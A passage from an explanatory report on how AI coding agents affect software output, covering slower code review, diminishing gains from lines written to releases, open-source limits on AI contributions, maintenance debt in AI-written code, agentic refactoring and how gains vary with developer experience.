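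Developers spent some of the time they saved writing code on reviewing code. Woodruff reports that the November version estimates a 22.7% fall in labour spent on coding and a 43.4% rise in labour spent on review. If both figures describe hours, a team saves time on the two combined only if it used to spend more than 1.9 hours coding for each hour of review (0.434/0.227). A team that spent 20 hours a week coding and five reviewing would save about 4.5 hours on coding and spend 2.2 more on review. A team that already spent as long reviewing as coding would work more hours than before, though it would also merge more changes.

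### More drafts or worse drafts

Agents could slow review by producing more drafts or by producing worse ones. Extra reviewers would clear a backlog of good drafts, but the August version concludes that if the drafts need more repair, the solution would have to be better AI tools.

Chen and Stratton's model of software production lets AI change both the amount of code and its quality, and review records give some idea of which has changed. The share of pull requests in which reviewers requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13%, according to Pipeline Mag, and comments per pull request rose too. If agents had only produced more drafts of the same quality, each would have waited longer, but reviewers would have sent back the same share as before. The average pull request did not get significantly bigger, so lower quality rather than size explains the extra comments. This fits METR's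 finding that maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

But reviewers may also have become stricter. One junior engineer told the researchers that after AI-written commits had caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Only one person could give approval on that engineer's project, and that person reviewed the work about once a week. Under such a rule, code of the same quality waits longer and probably gets more comments. Comparing adopters with later adopters cannot separate the rule's effect from the tool's, because the company introduced the rule as a result of adopting the tool. This is one case from 21 interviews, so how much of the delay such rules cause is unknown.

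Agents may also have brought other changes that add review comments. Developers use them to work in unfamiliar code, where reviewers would have more to correct even if a person had written it. By March 2026, AI review tools were writing 23.3% of the review comments in these firms, so some of the extra comments may come from those tools. He et al. counted only people's comments in their study of a single company, where review bots produced about half of all comment events.

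At that company, the pull requests developers added after adopting AI were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes, so reviewers had more pull requests to read and more code in each.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub instead of firms, and looked at releases as well as merges. A developer in 2025 with no visible trace of AI might still have used it privately, so for a comparison group without AI they matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. People also tend to try new tools when they are starting a busy spell, so the matched developer had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison for two coding tools without AI and found very small effects.

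The gains shrink at each stage.

| Stage | Output after adopting completions and both kinds of agent, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Completions alone show the same decline in gains, from 228% more lines of code to 36% more commits and 10% more releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work independently, because they can't release software themselves.

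These multiples average each developer's own percentage change, so someone who writes little counts as much as someone who writes a lot. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but their combined output rises only about 11%. The top row is the least reliable. Before adopting an agent, developers changed about 26,000 lines a week on average, but the typical developer changed between 1,000 and 1,600. The average is so much higher because a few people commit enormous files. Demirer and colleagues cap the most extreme values, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

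The estimate for releases is based on 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code adopters whose commits the researchers analysed. The method divides by each developer's earlier output, so it can include only those who had released something in the 11 weeks before. The data also cover only public projects and people who adopted the tools by December 2025, before the agents of 2026 existed.

To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the output of the stage below and human effort. Suppose a tool multiplies the lower stage's output by A while people put in the same effort as before. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

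[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the one below. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code yields 0.5% more output at the next stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code makes up for missing human effort. Extra code can't make up for it at all when σ is zero, but does so easily when σ is above one. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

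With θ set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. In this model, better tools for writing code soon stop raising output much unless people also get faster at the later stages, and a modest tool for review or release can be worth more than a powerful one for writing code.

The formula holds human effort fixed, which makes the limit look tighter than it is. Chen and Stratton found that firms shifted labour from coding to review, which lets more code through. Murat Demirbas, a computer scientist who discussed the paper on a blog, objects to treating programming as a production line, because the work does not proceed in neat stages and one commit often changes fifty files. He still finds the simplification useful for showing how coordination and human approval slow the later stages.

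The decline may also have causes other than a bottleneck. When code takes less effort to write, people write more that they never meant to release, such as experiments and small tools for themselves. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell why a piece of code went no further.

They do have evidence on software released to the public. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, modestly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of the apps found almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

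The most useful of these numbers for estimating time saved is the 20% rise in releases with supervised agents. If developers worked the same hours and the releases were comparable, each release took about 17% less time (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). The study did not measure hours, and it counts a release with one small fix the same as a major one. But 17% is much less than you would expect from an eightfold increase in lines of code.

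### Open-source projects that restrict AI contributions

Open-source maintainers have the same review queue but fewer ways to shorten it. Many are unpaid and can't assign some of the reading to a colleague, while anyone with an account can submit changes. Suppose a stranger spends five minutes having an agent write a change, the maintainer needs 25 minutes to read it, and one such change in five is good enough to merge. The maintainer then spends 125 minutes reading for each change she merges. In the invoice example, an author using an agent took 60 minutes on average, so this maintainer would do better to ignore the strangers and prompt an agent herself.

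Before AI, the effort of writing a change kept most people from sending careless ones. Contributors who stayed learned from the reviews and sometimes became maintainers, which made up for some of the time reviewers had spent on them. Contributors who paste review comments into an agent learn much less.

Several well-known projects have set limits.

| Project | Date | Restriction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
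| Gentoo, a version of Linux | April 2024 | Banned contributions made with AI tools | Copyright, quality and ethics |
| NetBSD, an operating system | May 2024 | Required written approval before anyone adds AI-generated code | Copyright |
| QEMU, which imitates computer hardware in software | June 2025 | Declined contributions containing AI-generated code | Unclear legal status of the code |
| Ghostty, a program for typing commands | August 2025 | Required contributors to disclose their use of AI | Reviewers' time |
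| curl, a tool for transferring data | January 2026 | Stopped paying rewards for reports of security faults | Too many worthless reports, many written by AI |
| tldraw, a drawing library | January 2026 | Began closing outsiders' pull requests automatically | Poor AI-written contributions |

The 2024 bans and QEMU's policy are weak evidence about how much work AI-written code makes for reviewers, because those projects worried mainly about who owns code that a model has produced. The later restrictions are more direct evidence. Curl's restriction covered security reports rather than code, but a maintainer has to investigate a false report much as she would a bad patch. Tldraw's developers work for a company, so the problem is not confined to volunteers. But these six projects made headlines, and they don't show how common such rules are.

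Banning AI code may also be an imprecise way to protect reviewers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five agents and from people in popular projects. Those from GitHub's Copilot agent each took several human reviews. Those from Claude Code waited longer for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the others. On several measures, including how often projects later reverted the change, the agents differed more from one another than they did as a group from people. If reviews take more time because pull requests are large, a project could limit the size of every pull request, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

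### Whether the delay is useful

Woodruff argues from the November results that reviews may be slower because reviewers are being more careful. Reviewers receive more code, and in a worse state, yet firms saw no significant change in bug reports per developer after they adopted agents. On this reading, much of the gap between the code that agents write and the work that firms finish is faulty code that reviewers caught and sent back. Only days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the extra code by approving changes without reading them, but withdrew the claim after seeing the data.

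The flat bug count supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Bugs are counted only after someone notices and reports them, which may take months, and the study has no data on outages. Woodruff adds that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

After firms adopted agents, a pull request waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. The extra review time may help reviewers catch more faults, but the extra wait can't, because no one is examining the code yet.

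Careful review can be worth doing and still reduce the time AI saves. Suppose agents' drafts add 15 minutes to each of 20 reviews, or 300 minutes in all, and the extra reading catches one fault that would have taken six hours to fix later. The team is 60 minutes better off than it would have been without the extra reading. But if developers writing by hand would not have made that mistake, the 300 minutes still have to be subtracted from whatever time developers saved by having agents write the code.

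Companies cannot quickly shorten the review queue by hiring, because new reviewers do not know the code. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A firm's review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of its software, which they learn by working on it.

Faster review could greatly increase software output. Woodruff reports a simulation in which Chen and Stratton project output to 2031. If review improves only at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. These projections depend heavily on the model, but managers will notice the gap. Woodruff worries that they will measure progress by the time to approval, which falls when reviewers have better tests and smaller changes to read, but also when they stop reading the changes.

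Some teams already merge more code with little or no human review. Osmani cites data from the analytics company Faros, in which pull requests merged with no review at all rose by 31.3%, even though the median review took more than five times as long. Faros sells products to teams with this problem, so it has an interest in alarming figures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests nearly doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than human reviewers did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes later reverted and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat through the end of the study in April 2026.

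## Refactoring and maintenance after the merge

A flat count of reverts and fixes shows that a team seldom had to remove merged code or repair it at once, but it does not measure how long the next developer needs to change that code. If a change duplicates a function, loads an unneeded library or bypasses a shared component, the extra work appears only when somebody works on the same part of the application, perhaps months later.

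### How a poor fit slows the next change

Suppose the shop merged the agent's discount code without reworking it. Six months later, the shop starts selling in Japan, where prices have no cents. A developer changes the shared money helper to round to whole yen, and the tests pass. Customers with discounts then see fractions of a yen, because the agent's code does its own rounding. The developer has to search the codebase for other places that round prices, work out whether each one differs on purpose, and change those that don't. If all of them had called the helper, she would have edited only that function.

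Searching for copies of code is slow because a developer can't tell when she has found the last one. If she has an independent 90% chance of finding each copy, she finds both of two copies 81% of the time, but all of six copies only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. One respondent maintained a six-stage approval system, first built by AI, in which changing one value meant editing six places.

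Unnecessary dependencies also add maintenance work. A dependency is outside code that the application loads, such as a library for handling dates. If the application already has a date library and an agent adds another, developers have to learn both, install security fixes for both and check that both still work whenever they upgrade something else. In the survey, 42.3% of respondents had encountered unnecessary dependencies in AI-written code and 35.8% had encountered version conflicts.

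Code that bypasses a shared component can add the most maintenance time, because a single exception means that developers can't rely on the component. The shop's audit layer exists partly so that the team can change how it stores orders by editing only that layer. If the team moves orders to a new database, the discount code's direct query will still go to the old one. Once developers find that query, they have to check all the other code too, because they can no longer assume that it uses the layer.

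Whether to repair a change before merging it depends on how often people will work on it again. Let f be the minutes needed to make the change fit now, d the extra minutes that the poor fit adds to each later change, and n the expected number of later changes that run into it. Repairing it now saves time if f is less than n × d. If the repair takes 15 minutes and the poor fit adds 20 minutes each time, repairing it now saves time when n is above 0.75. A script that someone runs once and deletes has an n of zero, so tidying it saves no time. For the money helper, n could be ten or more.

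Researchers have rarely measured n or d. They have counted things that should correlate with them, such as warnings, complexity and reverts, and one group has directly timed the next developer to work on the code.

### AI-written C++ at Google

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, followed 3.52 million code changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Most researchers have to infer afterwards which code an AI wrote, but Google's tools recorded the origin of each piece of text as it entered a file. The researchers could therefore follow AI-written code through review and into running products. Its share of new code rose from 29% to 69% over the year. They studied quality in 10.46 million lines of C++.

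| C++ changes | AI-written, relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review threads the author had to resolve before merging | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

Tran and colleagues describe the review figures as unadjusted. The median AI-written change touched 89 lines in three files, compared with 33 lines in two files for the median human-written change. Reviewers would probably raise more objections to a change 2.7 times as long, whoever wrote it. The ratios therefore show that AI-written changes took more reviewing, but not that the code was worse line for line.

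The lower revert rate suggests that reviewers and automated checks caught most of the serious faults before the merge. Tran and colleagues conclude that the burden of AI-written code shifts from sudden failures to lasting maintenance and computing use. They have direct evidence on computing use, but for maintenance they rely mainly on warnings from automatic checkers, since they did not measure how long later developers took to change the code.

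Those warnings are less alarming than their labels. AI-written code had 1.15 times as many "interface and coupling" findings per thousand lines as human-written code, but two mechanical checks produced 98.95% of all the findings in that category. One concerns which header files (lists of available functions) a file loads, and the other concerns code that is in a header file but belongs elsewhere. Such faults can slow builds, but they are usually quick to fix and have little in common with tangled architecture or skipping an audit layer.

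On several other measures of maintainability, the AI-written code did slightly better. It had 20% fewer findings about naming and local documentation, 8% fewer about tangled control flow and 3% fewer about dead or redundant code. But the checkers examine code locally, so they would not detect a new function that repeats one in a distant file.

Tran and colleagues found that AI-written code used about twice as many loops as human-written code and called the standard library much less often. They give the difference in library calls as 0.4 times the human rate in one place and as 30% to 40% less in another. They suspect that general-purpose models lack enough information about the company's own libraries. If a programmer later speeds up a shared function, a loop that does the same job without calling that function won't get faster.

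The products also ran less efficiently. Over the year, computing use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for functions written mostly by AI and 1.25 times for those written mostly by humans, a relative difference of about 5%. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI functions and 1.25 times for the human ones, a relative difference of about 8%. This adds to Google's spending on machines and electricity, but it takes up developers' time only if someone later has to make the code faster.

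Developers at Google chose when to use AI, so the two groups of changes may differ in difficulty, author experience or part of the codebase. The AI category also combines simple completions with agents and covers a year's worth of models, so Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the older models caused most of the problems.

The researchers also tested whether advice could prevent some of the inefficiency. They took 50 C++ functions that each had at least one efficiency warning, deleted the bodies and had an agent rewrite them from the inputs, outputs and intended logic. The agent received a plain prompt, a prompt with general advice or a prompt that named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid. Three runs for each function and prompt produced 450 new versions.

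| Version | Efficiency warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1.28 | – |
| Plain prompt | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| General advice | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Specific advice | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Specific advice cut the warnings by 11.1% compared with the plain prompt and raised the efficiency score by 31%. Tran and colleagues argue that the weaknesses come largely from how companies set up the tools, not from a limit of the models. The results give this some support, but most of the warnings remained. The efficiency score is 1 for a rewritten function that beats the original, 0.5 for one that equals it and 0 for one that does worse, so an average of 0.385 means that the rewritten functions still did worse than the originals more often than they did better.

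### Timing the next developer

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly measured the effort of later maintenance. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI. Nearly all participants were professionals, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

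The median developer took 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written by hand. Chance could easily explain the difference, since the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster with the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code was also about the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeScene's scale of 1 to 10. CodeScene employs the lead author, but the completion times do not depend on its scale.

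The experiment is good evidence against a very large slowdown for the next developer, but it does not rule out a moderate one. A slowdown of 38 minutes would be about a fifth of the time the hand-written code took. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium effect reliably. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 17% chance for a small one.

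The times are imprecise. Almost half the participants across both phases took breaks, so the researchers largely replaced the recorded times with participants' own estimates. Only a third of the people assigned to the second task submitted a working solution. Many of the others may never have started, but the results also leave out anyone who gave up because the code was hard to understand.

Code that fit poorly with the rest of the application also could do little harm in this experiment, because the original application had about 2,500 lines and few shared components that a developer could overlook. The developers in the first phase worked in late 2024 and mostly used completions and chat. None handed the whole task to an independent agent. They read and steered what the AI wrote, which may be why the next person could work with it. Developers who extended AI-assisted solutions more often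 made an already complicated method worse (55% against 31%), but those who extended hand-written solutions more often added long lists of simple values passed between methods (26% against 8%).

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not added one. It compared how the two groups changed each month until August 2025.

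In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. On average, warnings from an automatic checker rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both stayed high. A later passage of the paper gives 25% for complexity. Nested conditions and loops, for example, raise the complexity score.

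Cursor mainly gave projects more code of roughly the usual quality, and most of the extra warnings came from that extra code. Once the researchers adjusted for the size of the codebase and how fast it was growing, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. Even after this adjustment, complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

He, Miller and colleagues also estimated whether complexity slows a project down. They report that doubling it cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but their model's coefficient, −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, appears to imply a fall of about 39%, since 2 to the power −0.718 is 0.61. In either case, a 42% rise in complexity is too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. They say complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel it. They think it likely that many developers also tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became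 frustrated and used it less.

Lines added are also a poor measure of progress. The median project had only three contributors, so many of them probably had little code review. The projects used tools from 2024 and early 2025, when Cursor's agent was new.

The study also tests the popular claim that AI fills codebases with copied code. GitClear, which sells code analytics, promoted this claim in a report based on data from 2023. Vendors' counts of duplication are weak evidence, because the companies sell products for dealing with the problem and because duplication in their customers' code may have risen for reasons other than AI. He, Miller and colleagues used a comparison group and found a 7% rise in the share of duplicated lines, which could be due to chance.

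That result doesn't settle the question either, because their checker usually counts code as duplicated only if at least ten statements in a row, or 100 words and symbols, match. It would miss the shop's second price function, which is only a few lines long and does the same job with different code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* showed that agents produce this kind of repetition.

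### What stays in the code, and what developers remember

Many faults in AI-written code disappear after the merge, though somebody usually has to remove them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 open-source projects. They found 484,366 new problems, 89.3% of them code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the problems they could trace, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project.

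GitHub's Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in a test program for Intel's depth cameras, but never defined the constant. The program crashed, and a maintainer added the missing line three weeks later. Liu and colleagues count that problem as gone, although fixing it took a person's time. Their figure for surviving problems also includes those in recent commits, which people have had little time to clean up. They tracked only AI-written commits, so they did not measure whether human-written code leaves more or fewer problems behind.

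In June 2026, Jahan and colleagues surveyed people who refactor and maintain AI-written code, and in September they interviewed 20 of the respondents. The most common complaints about AI-written code were needless complexity (68.6% of respondents), difficulty of maintenance (46.0%) and duplication (43.1%). One team spent two days debugging an AI-written module before rewriting it from scratch. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees had done corrective work, from removing unrequested changes to restructuring the architecture. Sixteen also had trouble finding out why AI-written code worked as it did.

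These accounts are more useful for explaining how developers lose time than for measuring how much they lose. The survey asked people to describe a case where AI had caused problems, and people are more likely to remember severe cases. Jahan and colleagues also recruited through social media and could not verify the incidents. When they asked for cases where AI had reduced technical debt or improved quality as well, the answers suggested that the tools both create rework and help with it. Rework was the most common theme among the problems, in 33 of 109 answers, and refactoring was the most common among the benefits, in 46 of 118.

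### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' use of different units. Google's AI-written code had only 8% more maintainability findings per thousand lines than its human-written code. The projects that adopted Cursor had 30% more warnings in total, mostly because they had more code. If a team writes 30% more code of the same quality, it has 30% more warnings to deal with. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the extra code is useful, which neither study measured.

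The size of the application and the time since the merge also matter. Code that fits poorly with the rest of an application takes no extra time until a developer runs into the problem, so an experiment with one extension to a 2,500-line program should find less harm than a study of a large system over several years. No study can yet show how much time developers spend maintaining code from the agents of late 2026 over two years, because the code isn't that old.

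The automatic checkers used in three of these studies are also poor at detecting the kind of misfit that takes the most time to fix. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures what happens when agents keep extending their own code as the requirements grow. Duplicated structure rose by 96%, while violations of the checker's rules rose by only 0.3% relative to the amount of code. The average number of complicated functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240, handling seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of conditions instead of a shared helper.

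Finally, the next developer in the experiment by Borg and colleagues had no AI. Most developers today would use an agent to extend the recipe search, and the code might be easier or harder for an agent to work with than for a person. An agent can search every file in seconds, so it loses less time to copies of the same code scattered across files. But it can also follow a bad example in the codebase and add another copy.

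### Whether agents make refactoring cheap

If agents can clean up code in minutes, poor fit matters much less. In the formula above, faster refactoring lowers both f, the time needed to repair a change now, and d, the time spent working around it later. A colleague took 20 minutes to remove the shop's second price function by hand. Suppose that with an agent it takes 3 minutes to write the request and 7 to read the result and check some invoices. The fix then takes half as much of the colleague's time, and the team can reasonably merge a few more imperfect changes.

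Agents already do a lot of refactoring. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in open-source Java projects and found that 26.1% had refactoring as a stated aim. Much of this refactoring was minor, and the most common operation was renaming a variable. The code became slightly simpler by some measures. Refactorings that changed both a method's code and how other code calls it shortened the method's class by a median of about 15 lines. But the median change in the number of known design problems was zero.

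The agents seldom worked on the faults that slow later changes most. Only 1.1% of their refactoring commits were meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% of refactoring by people, and 4.6% were meant to make code reusable, compared with 12.9%. The figures for people come from an earlier study of Microsoft developers, so the comparison is loose. The difference also reflects what developers asked for. An agent asked to tidy a file will probably tidy that file and not look for copies of its functions elsewhere.

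Agents appear to find it much harder to identify what to refactor than to do the refactoring. *CodeTaste* (2026) cites a score of 75% for GPT-5.1 Codex on a benchmark where the instructions state exactly what to change. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which agents had to find the necessary changes themselves, and their choices reached only 7.7% alignment with what developers chose. This doesn't prove that the agents' choices were bad, since there is often more than one sensible way to improve a codebase. But a team can't yet count on an agent to notice unprompted what needs refactoring.

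Larger refactorings are also hard for models to carry out. Shi and colleagues collected 170 real refactorings in seven programming languages, with an average of 11.5 files changed in each. In one, developers of NASA's flight software moved 244 files to a new shared starting point. Experts rewrote each task as a precise specification, and tests checked whether the refactoring was complete. The best model completed 41.2% of the tasks. Failed attempts typically changed too few files.

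An agent that succeeds on 41% of refactorings can still save time. Suppose a refactoring takes 240 minutes by hand. With an agent, writing the request takes 10 minutes, reading the result takes 60, and repairing a failed attempt takes another 100. Since 59% of attempts fail, the average is 10 + 60 + 0.59 × 100 = 129 minutes, a little over half the time by hand. The computing cost hardly matters, as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 38.8% of tasks, averaged $4.77 per task.

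This saving depends on noticing the failures. If an agent moves nine of twelve files to a new shared component and the tests pass, the codebase has two ways of doing the same thing, and the next developer has to find out which is current. The benchmark's tests were designed to catch this, but a company's own tests mostly check behaviour, which refactoring doesn't change. Someone has to compare the result with a list of every place that should have changed. A text search can often produce that list, but not when the old code took several forms.

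Reviewers also have more to check when an agent mixes refactoring with other work. Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of the agents' refactorings were in commits whose descriptions did not mention refactoring. A reviewer who expects a bug fix must then work out which changed lines alter the program's behavior. The researchers advise developers to have agents put refactoring in separate commits or pull requests, and suggest that people identify badly structured code and leave the mechanical restructuring to agents.

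Refactoring usually takes the least effort before the merge, when the author still knows what the change is for and the agent may still have the relevant files in its context window. A colleague who returns to the code six months later has to work out its purpose and find those files again, even with a better agent. Waiting makes more sense for code that may never change again, and for large refactorings that newer models are likely to do better. Shi and colleagues studied models from early 2026, and Horikawa and colleagues studied agents from 2025, so both sets of results probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

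## How the answer depends on the developer's skill

A developer can rework AI-written code before merging it only if she notices that it fits badly with the codebase. Whether she notices depends on her skill, but studies of AI coding tools use "skill" to mean three different things.

General programming ability covers skills that carry over to any job, such as reading code quickly and finding the cause of a bug. Codebase familiarity is how well a developer knows the particular code she is changing. Practice with AI tools is knowing what to ask for, how much to hand over at once and when to give up on a draft. In the shop example, an able programmer would notice that the agent's discount code rounds once at the end and wonder whether that is right. Someone familiar with the codebase would know that the money helper exists. Someone practiced with agents would have told the agent to look for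 existing helpers first.

Developers often have some of these skills but not others. A programmer with 20 years' experience doesn't know an online shop's code on her first day there, while a junior who has maintained its checkout for two years may know that part better than anyone. Researchers usually measure experience by whatever is easiest to find, such as years of work, job title or past commits.

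### Two developers and one task

Skill and familiarity with the codebase shorten both the time a developer needs to do a task by hand and the time needed to read and repair an AI draft. An expert may therefore save more or less time with AI than a newcomer would on the same task.

| Invented minutes | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| By hand (H) | 45 | 120 |
| Requesting the draft and waiting (P) | 10 | 10 |
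| Reading and checking it (R) | 20 | 30 |
| Repairing it if necessary (F) | 40 | 60 |
| Total with AI if every draft is usable | 30 | 40 |
| Total with AI if half are usable | 50 | 70 |
| Total with AI if none are usable | 70 | 100 |

The expert saves time only if 10 + 20 + (1 − q) × 40 is less than 45, so more than 62.5% of drafts must be usable. In general, the break-even share is 1 − (H − P − R)/F. For the newcomer this share is below zero, so he saves his own time even if he has to repair every draft.

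The expert's result depends much more on the quality of the tool than the newcomer's does. If a better model raises the share of usable drafts from 50% to 80%, the expert goes from losing 5 minutes per task to saving 7, while the newcomer, who was already saving time, saves more. Small changes in how the expert works also matter. If she does something else while the agent runs, and P falls to 5 minutes, her break-even share drops to 50%. A trial of experts can therefore find a slowdown one year and a speedup the next.

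The newcomer's saving is less certain than it looks, because he can repair only the faults he notices. Suppose half the drafts need repair, but he notices the problem in only half of those because he has never heard of the audit layer. He then repairs a quarter of all drafts and averages 10 + 30 + 0.25 × 60 = 55 minutes. That is 15 minutes faster than if he had noticed every fault, but a quarter of his changes reach the reviewer with a fault. If finding, explaining and repairing each of those faults takes more than 60 minutes in total, the team would have spent less time if he had caught them himself.

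The team may still save time overall when a newcomer uses AI instead of working by hand. He saves 65 minutes per task, so the missed faults cancel the gain only if each takes more than 260 minutes to fix, and he would have made some mistakes by hand as well. But the newcomer saves his own time, while much of the extra work falls to the few people who know the code.

### Larger gains for beginners with completions

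In the 2022 web-server trial, Peng and colleagues estimated that each additional year of professional programming reduced the time saved with Copilot by about 8 minutes. Everyone started on the same unfamiliar task, and Copilot was not yet on general sale, so the participants differed mainly in general ability. The estimate is weak evidence because a relationship this strong would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, only 70 developers completed the task and the survey, and the researchers tested eight characteristics at once. They had stronger evidence that people who programmed for more hours a day, who are unlikely to be beginners, gained more.

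The experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company were much larger. Walsh reports in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that recent hires and developers in junior positions completed 27% to 39% more tasks with access to Copilot, while more senior developers completed 8% to 13% more. If hours and task sizes stayed the same, juniors spent 21% to 28% less time on each task and seniors 7% to 12% less.

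Developers gained more if they were recent hires, who know the codebase less well, or juniors, who have less general experience. But these groups were also more likely to use the tool when given access, which may explain part of the difference. Cui and colleagues estimate that completed tasks rose 26% overall, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the figures for separate groups are rough. The researchers also could not see the code, and they would have counted a junior's additional tasks as a gain even if those tasks took a senior colleague longer to review.

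### Slower on the tasks developers know best

METR's early 2025 trial offers the most direct evidence on familiarity. For the later half of the tasks, Becker and colleagues asked developers to rate their experience with that type of task from 1 (none) to 5 (expert), before they knew whether they could use AI. Developers also rated how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 for experience, and more on tasks they could do largely from memory.

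Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They randomized access to AI but not task familiarity, so the familiar tasks may have differed in other ways.

The developers' accounts fit the ratings. One had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points such as before a commit, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a codebase, saw no way for an agent to do better there. A third learned from Cursor that their own project had a helper function for tests.

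A developer's familiarity with the code varies from task to task. A developer who has worked on the shop's code for years and knows the checkout thoroughly may be close to a newcomer in the code that prints shipping labels. All 16 developers in the trial were long-standing contributors, so it compared familiar tasks with less familiar ones, not experts with newcomers.

### Experienced developers and agents

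A developer using an agent has to describe the whole task and judge the result, which may favour more experienced developers. Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, studied this using data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor, which added an agent in November 2024.

*What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. With code completions, however, less experienced developers accepted more. Sarkar suggests, in a passage LeadDev quotes, that agents may shift programming from typing code to giving instructions and evaluating the results.

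Experienced developers accepted 6% more of the agent's edits, which is a small difference. If the average developer accepted half of the edits, experienced developers would accept 53%. They were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before it wrote any code, and people who planned first accepted more of its code.

A higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that a developer saves more time. In Cursor's account of the study, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz offers three possible reasons why experienced developers have a higher rate. They may give the agent better instructions, judge its code more confidently, or work on clearly defined tasks that are easier for an agent. Better instructions would be a gain from skill, but easier tasks would not.

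Acceptance can also rise because people miss faults. Designers who used the agent accepted its code 14% more often than engineers did. Designers are presumably worse at judging code, so they may have noticed fewer problems, like the newcomer who repaired too few drafts.

Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, measured output instead. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. Their examples of human code were functions from 2018, before capable models existed. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. They then ran the program on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers, and compared each American developer's quarterly commits at different levels of AI use.

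By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions of developers in the United States. Moving from no AI to that level was associated with 6.2% more commits among senior developers and no statistically significant change among early-career developers. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers understand AI code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. Yet people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

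Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) first drew the opposite conclusion in *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the study. They reported that newcomers used AI most and reasoned that this would narrow the gap between juniors and seniors, other things being equal. When they estimated the gains separately for each group, the gap appeared more likely to widen, so heavy use of a tool is poor evidence that it helps.

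The published result covers only open-source Python code up to 2024, before most developers used agents. The researchers counted commits without judging their quality, and developers chose how much AI to use. The change among juniors was not statistically significant, but it could still be a small gain.

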